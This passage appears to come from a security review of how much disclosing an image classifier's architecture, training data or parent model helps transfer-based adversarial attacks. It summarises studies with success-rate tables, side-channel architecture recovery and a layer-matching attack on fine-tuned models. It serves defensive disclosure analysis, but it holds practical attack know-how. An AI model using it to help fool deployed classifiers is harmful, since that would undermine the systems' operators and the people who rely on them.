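In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) tried to work out a hidden network's design from its answers, then used what they learned to attack it. They started with MNIST because a digit classifier takes only about five minutes to train. They trained 10,000 classifiers that differed in twelve attributes, including the number of layers, the training algorithm and the part of the dataset used. They then trained a "metamodel" to predict a model's attributes from its answers to 100 fixed images. Its average accuracy was 73.4%, against 34.9% for chance. A version that used query images optimized for the task reached 80.1%.

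These results depend on access to the probability that the target assigns to every digit. When the metamodel was given only the most likely digit, its accuracy fell to 39.5%, barely better than guessing. This supports the NCSC's advice to give ordinary users no more output than they need, but limiting output doesn't guarantee that the design stays secret. Oh and colleagues used the label a network gave one specially made image to tell, with 94.8% accuracy, whether the network used max pooling, a step that shrinks the image between layers.

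The next experiment used 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five families, each a set of networks built to the same plan at different sizes, such as the ResNets. The metamodel identified the right family 90.4% of the time after 100 queries and 94.8% after 1,000. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The attack that followed is one of the few direct tests of the second premise. It was untargeted and used 100 images.

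| What the attacker knows | Surrogates | Images the target got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | The target itself | 100% |
| The family | Other networks in that family | 86.2% |
| The family, as guessed by the metamodel | Other networks in the guessed family | 85.7% |
| Neither the target nor its family | One network from each of the five families | 82.2% |

Knowing the family raised the attack's success rate by 4.0 percentage points. For an attacker who could first query the target and infer the family, being told it added only 0.5 points. Both figures slightly understate the effect, because they include images that the target got wrong even before the attack, about 31% on average. If all of those stayed wrong, the attack fooled the target on about 80% of the remaining images when the attacker knew the family and 74% when the attacker didn't, a gain of about six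 points.

The benefit also varied widely between families. Knowing the family added 12 points against ResNets and 10 against DenseNets, but only 2 or 3 against the two VGG families. The informed attacker did 6 points worse than the uninformed one against SqueezeNets. This may be because the SqueezeNet family had only two members, which left the informed attacker with a single surrogate.

Knowing the family appears to help much more if the uninformed attacker picks a single family and picks wrongly. Averaged over all such mistakes, the target got 61% of the images wrong, about 25 points below the rate when the attacker knew the family. The gain is only 4 points if the uninformed attacker instead spreads the attack over several public networks. Since that takes no special skill, 4 points is the fairer estimate.

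### Recovering the exact design from a power cable

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tried to recover the whole architecture rather than just its family. They held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the power cable of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most neural networks, while it classified one batch of images. Each kind of operation draws a different amount of current, so the magnetic field around the cable reflects the sequence of layers. One neural network turned the signal into a list of layers, and others estimated each layer's settings. A final calculation adjusted the estimates until neighbouring layers fitted together.

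The method identified the exact sequence of layers for 40 of the 64 test networks and estimated the settings of convolutional layers correctly 96 to 97% of the time. The attacker must be close to the machine and ideally have the same GPU model to practise on, so the method is a greater worry for a company that installs its model on a customer's premises than for one that runs it in its own guarded data centre.

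Maia and colleagues then trained each recovered architecture on CIFAR-10, which the targets were also trained on, and used the resulting models as surrogates for untargeted attacks. For comparison, they trained surrogates with the target's exact architecture. They call these "white-box" surrogates, although these models don't have the target's weights. The first column of results is an average over four GPU models, and the last column shows the best of the five surrogates with a different design.

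| Target | Recovered architecture | Exact architecture | Best mismatched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 97.2% (ResNet-34) |
| ResNet-34 | 92.6% | 92.5% | 90.7% (ResNet-18) |
| ResNet-101 | 88.3% | 93.0% | 82.3% (ResNet-34) |
| VGG-11 | 63.6% | 60.2% | 54.0% (ResNet-101) |
| VGG-16 | 69.5% | 74.3% | 86.6% (ResNet-18) |
| AlexNet | 61.1% | 62.7% | 40.0% (VGG-11) |

The recovered architectures worked about as well as the exact ones, so withholding the design protects very little if the power cable is left exposed. It is less clear how much knowing the exact design helped. For the two smaller ResNets, another ResNet did almost as well as the exact match, and for VGG-16, all three ResNets did better. The exact match made a large difference only for AlexNet, which dates from 2012 and is the oldest of the six networks.

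An attacker could not pick the best mismatched surrogate for each target in advance, but could use the same one every time. A ResNet-34 surrogate would have fooled the six targets 73.6% of the time on average, compared with 80.1% for surrogates that matched each target's architecture, so disclosure would have added 6.5 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from one target, AlexNet. Without it, the averages are 81.8% and 83.5%.

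Differences of this size are hard to separate from chance, so comparing one pair of models gives little evidence of how much knowing the architecture helps. Against VGG-16, the four recovered surrogates ranged from 55% to 77%, although all four were meant to copy the same design. Some of that spread may come from errors in the recovery and some from randomness in training, which Katzir and Elovici showed matters a great deal even when nothing else changes.

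A mismatched surrogate can also outperform a matching one simply because the resulting attack changes the image more. *Almost for Free* (2026) attacks image classifiers with simple filters, each optimised to fool a particular network. A filter optimised for a VGG network was slightly better at fooling a ResNet than the filter optimised for that ResNet. The paper attributes this to the VGG filter distorting the image slightly more. Greater distortion is unlikely to explain the VGG-16 result above, since Maia and colleagues set the same limit on the change for every surrogate.

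Knowing the architecture helped more in their MNIST experiment. They downloaded four uncommon digit classifiers, two convolutional and two fully connected. One of the convolutional networks was fooled by 88% of attacks built on its own architecture, but by no more than 24% of those built on any of the other three. They don't explain why. This result and the AlexNet one suggest that knowing the architecture helps most when the target is unlike anything the attacker would otherwise have tried. That lends some support to OWASP's advice to favour technology that attackers know less well, although two networks are weak evidence for a design policy.

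### Whether attacks stay within the family

Two larger studies seem to disagree about how much it helps to match the target's architecture. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested attacks between all 306 pairs of 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families. Untargeted attacks with many small steps transferred almost perfectly between ResNets of different depths, among DenseNets and among VGG networks. They often transferred much worse between families, except that adversarial examples made on VGG networks fooled nearly every model. Su and colleagues suggest this is because the other networks developed from VGG's plain convolutional design, but they didn't test the idea.

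On this account, an attacker who knows the target model's family can expect to succeed, and one who doesn't should use VGG. Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. Similarity between the networks can't fully explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

Some of the gap between families may come from input size rather than architecture. The networks take images of different sizes, and Su and colleagues found that resizing an adversarial example makes it much less likely to transfer. They cropped the image or added a border instead, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. An attacker who knows the target's input size could prepare the attack at that size, so part of the apparent benefit of knowing the family may come from knowing the preprocessing.

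*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) studied this question on commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The researchers combined surrogates, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings and made 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying gender. For object recognition, none of the three surrogates they compared (Inception-v3, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) was best in every comparison, and VGG no longer stood out.

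Much of the difference comes from the targets. Su and colleagues attacked well-known research networks whose designs they knew, so they could tell which surrogates matched. Mao and colleagues didn't know what the four companies were running. They found that no one surrogate family was best when results were averaged over the four services, but a matching surrogate could still help against an individual service. If one company used something like a ResNet and another something like an Inception network, each matching surrogate would do well on one service and badly on another, and the average would hide the benefit of matching.

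The training data differed as well. Su and colleagues tested only ImageNet classifiers, so architecture was one of the main differences between their networks. Mao and colleagues trained their surrogates on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 pictures each, while the companies train on their own, far larger datasets. When surrogate and target already differ this much, sharing an architecture may do little to help the attack.

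The two studies also defined success differently. Su and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if the network's answer was wrong, even if it only mistook one breed of dog for another. Commercial services return several labels with a score for each, and a photograph of a baseball may be labelled "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand which labels fitted each original class. They used a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if none of those labels scored above a cut-off, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. With ResNet surrogates, the average untargeted success rate was 23% against Google, 19% against Baidu, 7% against Amazon and 6% against Alibaba.

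The other results in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* also suggest that architecture matters little against real services. The choice of service explained the most variation in the success of untargeted attacks on object recognition, followed by the choice of attack algorithm, and simple single-step methods did better than their many-step versions. The surrogate's size had an irregular effect. VGG-16 beat VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 by about eight points, while the depth of a ResNet made no clear difference for object recognition. An attacker could hardly have predicted these effects from a published description of the target.

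In one test, Mao and colleagues did not use the surrogate's gradients. They changed every colour value in the image by a tenth of its range, up or down at random, and repeated this until the surrogate made a mistake. These images fooled Google 39% of the time, Baidu 37%, Alibaba 25% and Amazon 17%, well above the averages for the ordinary attacks. The change is larger than in most of those attacks and would be easier to see, but an attacker who doesn't need to hide it can gain more by making it larger than by finding out how the service is built.

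### Convolutional networks and transformers

As far as anyone outside the four companies knows, all the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 surrogates and targets discussed so far were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses a mechanism called attention to relate every patch to every other. It differs from a convolutional network much more than a ResNet differs from a VGG network.

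*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) measured untargeted transfer between four vision transformers, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional networks first trained on a much larger dataset. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for all of these models except one transformer, which is partly convolutional. "Same design" means a second copy of the target that Mahmood and colleagues trained themselves. The other two columns give results for the best surrogate of each kind.

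| Target | Same design | Same family, different design | Another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 (transformer) | 95.8% | 57.1% | 8.6% |
| ViT-B-16 (transformer) | 99.6% | 84.1% | 20.3% |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 89.6% | 88.9% | 13.7% |
| BiT-50x1 | 100.0% | 75.9% | 61.0% |
| BiT-101x3 | 100.0% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 85.9% | 83.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-164 | 85.7% | 87.2% | 29.0% |

The large drop usually comes between the second and third columns. An attacker who knows only that the target is a transformer can expect to fool it most of the time, but one who uses a convolutional surrogate mostly fails. Among the ResNets, the exact number of layers made no difference once the attacker had the right family.

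Knowing the exact architecture helped considerably for the BiT models and some of the transformers, but the architecture itself may explain little of that gain. Pretraining these models takes a lot of compute, so the second copy was probably adapted to CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights as the target. If it was, the first column shows the benefit of sharing pretrained weights as well as an architecture. The ResNets don't have this problem, and their first two columns are nearly identical.

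The family pattern has exceptions. Attacks made on a transformer fooled BiT-101x3 more often than attacks made on the smaller BiT model did. On ImageNet, attacks between the two BiT models succeeded only 25 to 28% of the time, while attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the smaller one 55% of the time. Input size also mattered. Attacks made on ViT-L-16 with 224-pixel images fooled the smaller ViT-B-16 90.9% of the time, but fooled a version of ViT-L-16 that took 512-pixel images only 64.5% of the time. In that case, knowing the image resolution would have helped an attacker more than knowing the number of layers.

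Later work has mostly confirmed the divide. *NAT* (2025) trains an attack on VGG-16 by disrupting individual neurons. With one attempt per image, it fooled 16 convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average, but seven transformers only 25.0%. The targets changed while the surrogate stayed the same, and some targets may be harder to fool, so the 59-point difference doesn't measure the gain from disclosure. The rate against transformers rose to 44.9% with 10 attempts and 53.5% with 40, so an attacker whose surrogate is from the wrong family can make up much of the difference with more queries.

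Transfer also tends to be easier from vision transformers to convolutional networks than the other way. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that untargeted attacks from the convolutional Inception-v3 to a vision transformer did significantly worse than attacks in the opposite direction. Mahmood and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where examples made on ViT-L-16 fooled the convolutional BiT-50x1 42.5% of the time, while the reverse attack succeeded only 5.7% of the time. An attacker who can't find out the target's family would therefore do better to guess that it is a transformer. This means that hiding the architecture protects a convolutional network less than it protects a transformer.

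Once an attacker knows that the target is a transformer, further details of its architecture can help very little. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested classifiers of medical images and found that attacks built on one vision transformer also worked on another 91.1% to 93.4% of the time. Even perfect knowledge of the target could raise that rate by no more than nine percentage points. Between convolutional networks the rate was 72% to 82.4%, so knowing the exact design could help more.

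*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) presents an attack designed to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, and it had a higher average success rate than the methods it was compared with. Awad and colleagues found that attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates transferred better in both directions than those made with ordinary surrogates. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that an attacker places in a scene, transfer from convolutional object detectors to transformer classifiers. That study didn't compare the patches with random patterns of the same size, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the picture.

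This research focuses on attackers who don't know the architecture. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, by default prepares every attack on a ResNet-50 and tests it on other convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. Better transfer methods make disclosure less useful to attackers if they help those who don't know the architecture more than those who do. We can't determine whether this is happening from benchmarks that leave out a surrogate with the target's architecture.

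Mahmood and colleagues also built a defence on this divide. They paired a transformer with a BiT model and chose one at random to classify each input. An attacker with all the CIFAR-10 training data, query access and a transformer surrogate failed on 57% of images. An attacker who had both models' weights and could combine their gradients succeeded between 74% and 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. They didn't test an attacker who knows both architectures and trains a surrogate of each, which would show whether the defence depends on keeping the designs secret.

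### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks transfer much less often. Su and colleagues found this for every attack method they tried, even though they counted an attack as successful if the chosen label was anywhere among the target model's top five predictions. VGG networks were again the best surrogates.

Mao and colleagues recorded a "matching rate", the share of images for which a service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. It averaged 10% for Google and Alibaba, 4% for Amazon and 3% for Baidu. A match is weaker than a true targeted success because any wrong label from the surrogate counted, and the service could return the correct label as well. Pretraining the surrogate on the whole of ImageNet raised the matching rate for objects but lowered the untargeted success rate, so how well a surrogate stands in for the target can depend on whether the attack is targeted.

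None of these studies gives targeted success rates with and without knowledge of the architecture for the same target. Knowing the architecture may help more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones, because the attacker needs a particular wrong output rather than any wrong output. How much more it helps is unknown, so a developer worried about targeted attacks can't rely on the untargeted figures.

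### The gain from disclosure

For untargeted attacks on image classifiers, the gain from knowing the architecture depends mostly on how much the attacker's default surrogate differs from the target. The gain is a few percentage points among common convolutional networks, but can be several dozen between convolutional networks and transformers. A developer who says only that the model is a transformer gives an attacker enough information to get most of that larger gain. But there are so few likely architecture families that an attacker could easily guess without being told, for example by sending two versions of each image, one made on a ViT-B-32 and one on a ResNet-164. At least one version would work about 73% of the time or more, based on the rates that Mahmood and colleagues measured.

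The table averages the published rates over the targets in each test. Where the uninformed attacker uses the same surrogate every time, that surrogate is the one that did best overall, and it sometimes happens to match the target, which overstates how well an uninformed attacker would do. But a skilled one might do even better, because the attacker in the table doesn't stop training early the way Miller and Vosoughi did, and combines surrogates only in the first two rows.

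| Study and test | Detail known | What the attacker uses without it | Success with it | Success without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, ImageNet | Family | One network from each of five families | 86.2% | 82.2% | 4.0 |
| Same, after querying the target | Family | The family inferred from its answers | 86.2% | 85.7% | 0.5 |
| Maia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Exact architecture | A ResNet-34 every time | 80.1% | 73.6% | 6.5 |
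| Same, MNIST | Exact architecture | One fully connected network every time | 90.0% | 70.2% | 19.8 |
| Mahmood and colleagues, CIFAR-10, eight targets | Exact architecture | A ViT-B-32 every time | 94.4% | 56.5% | 37.9 |
| Same, two ResNet targets | Family | The best surrogate from another family | 85.4% | 27.9% | 57.5 |
| Same, two ResNet targets | Exact architecture, with the family already known | The other ResNet | 85.8% | 85.4% | 0.4 |

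## How much it helps to know the training data

In most of the experiments on architecture, the surrogate was trained on the same images as the target. This is convenient for researchers because anyone can download ImageNet or CIFAR-10, along with models already trained on them. An outsider attacking a company's model rarely has the company's data. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) checked how researchers had tested 18 published attacks. In nearly all the tests, the surrogate and target had the same training data and list of labels.

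Training the surrogate and the target on the same data makes attacks look stronger than they would be for an ordinary attacker, because the two models then share more fragile patterns. It also means the architecture results measure only how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker who already has the data, and the gain could be quite different for one who doesn't. When Mao and colleagues attacked commercial services with surrogates trained on other data, no surrogate architecture was clearly better than the rest.

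In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked when an attacker would realistically know nothing about a model but have its exact training set. They noted that many companies discuss the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. An attacker will therefore usually know less about the data than about the architecture.

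### What there is to know about a dataset

Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. Someone trying to obtain drugs might want to fool it. What this person knows about the training data could fall anywhere on a scale:

- The task and classes: the model grades pain, and it uses certain grades.
- The source: the pictures show adult patients in emergency departments.
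- Part of the dataset: the hospital combined its own pictures with a public collection, which the attacker can download.
- The exact dataset: the attacker has every picture and its label.

An attacker can guess a model's task, but its classes are harder to guess. Medicine has several ways of defining and grading pain, and antivirus products differ in how they sort malware into families. In 2021, the image-recognition company Clarifai documented only a minimum number of classes for many of its models. Some commercial systems have millions of classes, more than an attacker could realistically reproduce.

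Releasing a private dataset helps an attacker more than naming it does, because the name may reveal the data's source but doesn't provide any images to train on. If the dataset is public, the name is enough, because the attacker can download the files.

### Same classes, different images

Richards and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much overlapping training data helps an attacker. They divided a dataset's classes and images between a surrogate model and a target model, and varied the overlap. Within the classes the two models had in common, they shared 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images. The number of training images stayed constant, so even a surrogate that shared no images with the target had just as many from the same dataset. Both models were ResNets of the same design, and the attacker sent no queries. The researchers measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy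 on altered test images from the common classes, averaged over five runs.

The attack should work better the more the two models share. The table gives the correlation between overlap and success, which can range from −1 to 1 and is positive if success tends to rise with overlap.

| Dataset | Classes in the full dataset | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
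| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack tended to do worse when the surrogate was trained on more of the target's training images. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs, sharing images helped the attack and sharing classes hurt it slightly. Richards and colleagues say they don't know why.

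One possible explanation is the number of images per class. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so each image has more influence on what a model learns about its class. With thousands of examples per class, a model may learn much the same thing from two separate samples, so having the target's own sample would add little. If this is right, withholding the exact dataset protects a hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare disease more than it protects a company with millions of photographs. Four datasets are too few to establish this explanation. The correlations also measure only how consistently attack success rises with overlap, so they can't be converted into percentage points gained.

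On the two datasets with 100 classes, results varied more from run to run when the models had few classes in common. An attacker who gets one attempt and needs some minimum success rate has to plan for a bad run, so knowing the label list would help by making the outcome easier to predict, even where it didn't raise the average. The gain from disclosure doesn't include this benefit.

Attackers can get much of the same predictability without the label list, but this takes far more computation. Richards and colleagues built a version of the attack that hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes and works out the best change to the image. It repeats this 100 times at every step and averages the results, so the final change doesn't depend on any particular class. With this attack, the number of shared classes made almost no difference to success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, though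 success still rose with the share of common images. A smaller test on ImageNet, with one run per setting, showed the same general trend.

They also trained both models to resist adversarial examples. On Mini-ImageNet, this lowered the target's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 points, and the loss was generally larger when the models shared fewer classes. Richards and colleagues suggest that adversarial training prepares a model only for attacks built on the same classes and data. Another possible reason is that the surrogates were adversarially trained too, and robust surrogates produce stronger attacks, as Awad and colleagues later found. Either way, a developer who tests an adversarially trained model only with surrogates trained on the same classes may overestimate its robustness.

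### Holding part of the dataset

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) gave an attacker between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The target was a ResNet-56, and the surrogate was a small convolutional network. The attacker discarded the original labels and queried the target for new ones, then made more images from these and labeled them the same way. For comparison, another attacker had the whole dataset with its original labels but sent no queries.

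The table shows the attack's success rate, calculated from the share of altered images that the target withstood. All figures are for the same many-step method, the most effective of the six tested against the undefended network.

| Training data held | Queries allowed | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| 25% | Yes | 40.3% | 9.0% |
| 50% | Yes | 57.4% | 17.4% |
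| 75% | Yes | 60.8% | 17.8% |
| 100% | Yes | 74.1% | 22.3% |
| 100% | No | 61.6% | 14.7% |

Going from 1% of the data to all of it raised untargeted success by 53 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because the attacker with the full dataset had more of the target's own images, more images overall, and more queries. This attack queries the target about every image it uses, so that attacker sent about a hundred times as many queries as the one with 1%.

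The attacker with 1% of the images has 500 pictures, too few to train a good classifier from scratch. A real attacker who lacked CIFAR-10 could collect thousands of photographs of cats, ships and lorries elsewhere. The experiment doesn't include that attacker, so it can't show how much disclosing CIFAR-10 helps attackers. It does show that queries can make up for missing data, since the attacker with 75% of the images and query access did about as well as the one with all the images and no queries.

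Demontis and colleagues found that cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth made little difference. The two results are compatible, because the models in this study only had to separate handwritten 8s from 9s, or malware from harmless apps. An attacker needs less data to learn a two-class task than to learn to distinguish ten kinds of colour photograph, and 5,900 digits was probably more than enough to begin with.

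How much the data helps also depends on the attack. Mahmood and colleagues tried a method that looks for the smallest change that will fool the surrogate. The target withstood at least 98.6% of these untargeted attacks however much of the training data the attacker had, and having the full dataset raised the success rate by less than one percentage point. Katzir and Elovici also had difficulty fooling the target with altered images that lay just past the surrogate's decision boundary.

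A strong defence can reduce the gain as well. Of the nine defences in the study, the most effective against the many-step attack on CIFAR-10 sent each image to several classifiers, each of which first altered it in its own secret way, and rejected the image unless all of them agreed. Against the strongest version of this defence, the attack's untargeted success rate rose only from 0.7% when the attacker had 1% of the training data to 7.4% when the attacker had all of it. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 17 percentage points, which many developers would find unacceptable. Still, a developer who can accept that loss has much less reason to worry about whether attackers have the training set.

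### Same task, different source

An attacker who knows the task but not the training data will usually collect their own data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) report in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* that when they tested the services of large technology companies, they needed data to train a surrogate but did not know what the companies had used.

They then ran an experiment with three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing, removed duplicates and errors, and kept 10,000 from each. They trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11) on each set, varying the balance between the two classes from equal numbers to one in five. This gave 72 models and about 13,000 tests.

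Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture but were trained on pictures from different search engines than when only the search engine was the same. On these tasks, knowing the architecture therefore seems more useful than knowing which search engine supplied the data. However, Google and Bing index much of the same web, so their pictures may be more alike than a private dataset and an attacker's imitation of it.

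Alecci and colleagues conclude that the choice of data source affects transfer, but their test can't show how much knowing the source helps. It compares surrogates trained on Bing images attacking models trained on Google images with the reverse, so the surrogate's source is wrong in both cases. For cats and dogs, the two directions gave nearly the same results. For men and women, attacks on the Google models worked better, but those models were also less accurate on unaltered pictures and may have been easier to fool. Measuring the benefit would require attacking the same target with surrogates trained on the right source and surrogates trained on the wrong one.

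The results on class balance are clearer. When the target was trained on four times as many pictures of women as men, attackers could easily make it misclassify pictures of men, whatever the balance in the surrogate's data, but they found it very hard to make it classify pictures of women as men. Matching the balance mattered less in this case than knowing which class was rare. Alecci and colleagues point out that this may be a problem for malware detection, where malicious examples are often the minority. Attackers also often won't need the developer to disclose which class is rare, because they can guess it from the nature of the task.

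### Building a dataset from scratch

Jalwana and colleagues tested the attacker's side of this more fully. They wrote a program that searched Flickr and Google for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and collected about two million pictures. They trained surrogates on small subsets with 2, 14 or about 25 classes and roughly 1,000 pictures per class. They then attacked three standard ImageNet networks by looking for a single pattern that fools a model when added to many different images. This is called a universal attack, and it is harder than tailoring a change to each image.

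The attack lowered the targets' accuracy by an average of 34 points when the three surrogates were each trained on two classes, 40 points when they were trained on 14, and 54 points when they were trained on 24. Some of the labels in the largest set aren't in ImageNet, so the extra classes seem to help even when they aren't the target's classes. This is probably because a model has to learn more about an image to sort it into 24 groups than into two.

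They then replaced these surrogates with networks of the same architectures trained on ImageNet itself, so the surrogate and target shared training data and all 1,000 classes.

| Surrogates | Best result with the attacker's own data | Result with the target's data and classes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 57.8 | 3.9 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 10.4 |
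| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 71.9 | 10.9 |

The results are drops in accuracy, in percentage points. The differences between attackers with and without ImageNet are the closest available estimate of how much disclosing a dataset helps an attacker, because the attacker without ImageNet seriously tries to replace it. They probably overstate the benefit, since that attacker's surrogates also had far fewer classes. An attacker who had already collected pictures for all 1,000 classes could train on all of them, but the paper doesn't report how well that would work.

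Attackers could also improve their results without learning anything about the target. With two-class surrogates, accuracy fell by 21 points when attackers used one network and by 34 when they used three, a larger gain than any in the last column.

The results were less regular when Jalwana and colleagues swapped the roles and used ImageNet networks to attack models trained on the collected pictures. When the target had 24 classes instead of 14, both four-network attacks did better, but the three-network attack did worse (27 points instead of 44). Jalwana and colleagues conclude that transfer improves as the surrogate and target become closer in number of classes. However, models with more classes were also easier to fool on average, which may explain part of the improvement.

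### Attacks with almost no matching data

Some attackers can't collect thousands of labelled pictures. Li, Guo and Chen (2020) studied such an attacker in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*. This attacker has at most 20 images from two classes, sends no queries and knows nothing about the target's data. An ordinary classifier memorises such a small set and learns little that applies to other pictures, so attacks built on it transfer badly.

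The attack instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. In the most effective version, the network was trained on two classes to turn every picture into a single chosen example of its class, so it had to learn what separates the two. The attacker trains a new autoencoder for each small group of pictures, which is slow but requires no special data.

The method cut the accuracy of Clarifai's celebrity recognition from 100% to 15.4%, using only ten face pictures to make each altered image. It worked about as well as an attack built on ArcFace, an already trained face-recognition model, so in this case the attacker would have gained almost nothing from access to a full face dataset. In other tests, attacks built on a few pictures only sometimes matched those built on large training sets. The method could also change pixels by up to a tenth of their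 range, as much as the random changes that Mao and colleagues tried, so some of its success may come from the size of the changes alone.

Unfamiliar labels should hinder targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, since an attacker can't easily steer a model towards a class that the surrogate has never seen. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, found that targeted attacks are still possible when the two models have no labels in common, and that their training data could be entirely separate too. They worked out which of the surrogate's classes correspond most closely to each of the target's, and used those as stand-ins. The attacker still has to know or discover the target's labels to match them up, so keeping the label list secret may hinder a targeted attack more than an untargeted one.

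### Which knowledge is worth having

For untargeted attacks, knowing the label list seems to give little help to a skilled attacker, who can hide classes at random as Richards and colleagues did. It may help more if the attacker uses standard methods or has only one attempt. None of these experiments isolates the effect of knowing the source.

The evidence conflicts most on whether having the exact training dataset helps an attacker. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that an attacker with as many suitable samples as the developer can build a similar model, so keeping the training data secret is meaningless. The CIFAR-10 result from Richards and colleagues fits this view, but their results on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet don't. On those two datasets, the attacker always had as many images as the target, from the same collection, but still did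 better with the target's own training images.

Much of the remaining disagreement between the studies comes from what the attacker has in place of the dataset. If the attacker starts with 500 pictures, the full dataset and many more queries together add about 50 points. If the attacker has built a substitute from web searches, the full dataset adds 4 to 11 points, and part of that comes from the extra classes. A published dataset thus helps mainly by supplying material the attacker couldn't have gathered. Almost anyone can gather everyday photographs, but few people can gather medical scans or a bank's fraud records, so publishing even part of such a dataset could help an attacker considerably.

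Publishing data sources also carries a risk that doesn't involve surrogates. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined large image datasets whose publishers release a list of web addresses instead of the pictures. Anyone who gains control of a listed address after its owner lets it lapse can change what later users download, and so tamper with the training data of future models. They estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, for about $60. Such an attacker can use a list of sources to find where to interfere, even if the list would be useless for building a surrogate. Publishers can withhold the list, or they can release it with a digital fingerprint of each file so that users can detect and discard anything that has changed.

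## How much it helps to know which model the target was built from

An attacker who has the target's architecture and training data still has to train a surrogate. Knowing the parent model can save them that work if the parent is public, because they can download its weights, which the developer adjusted to make the target.

### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

To fine-tune an image classifier, the developer copies the parent's layers, replaces the last one with a new layer for the new labels, and trains the result on their own pictures. They can also freeze some of the copied layers, which keeps those weights exactly as they were. If *w*₀ stands for the parent's weights in the copied layers, the target's weights in those layers are

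$$w = w_0 + \Delta$$

where Δ is the change made by fine-tuning. It is zero in the frozen layers and often small in the others. A published architecture tells the attacker only how many numbers *w* contains and how they fit together, whereas the parent's name gives them *w*₀. How much that helps depends largely on the size of Δ.

Few developers can avoid starting from a parent model. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a public face-recognition model to recognise 65 new people from ten pictures each, and the result was 93.47% accurate. The same architecture trained from random weights did little better than guessing. Good parent models also take a lot of data and computing power to train, so many developers start from the same few.

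### Image classifiers with a known parent

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could use the parent to fool the fine-tuned model. Their attack relies on the fact that each layer of a network receives only what the layer before it passes on. Let *T*ₖ(*x*) be the list of numbers that the parent computes from image *x* at layer *K*, the last frozen layer. The attacker takes an image *x* and another image *x*ₜ from the class that the target should give by mistake, and looks for an altered image *x′* that solves

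$$\min_{x'} \; \| T_K(x') - T_K(x_t) \| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) < P$$

Here *d* measures how different the altered image looks from the original, and *P* is a limit small enough that people shouldn't notice the change. If the two lists match, the target's later layers receive the same input for both images and must give both the same label, whatever the developer trained those layers to do. The attacker doesn't need the developer's data and sends no queries while preparing the image.

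They tried this on four tasks, and for each one used the form of fine-tuning that gave the most accurate model. The attacker knew the parent model and which layers the developer had frozen.

| Task | Parent | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
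| 43 types of traffic sign | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
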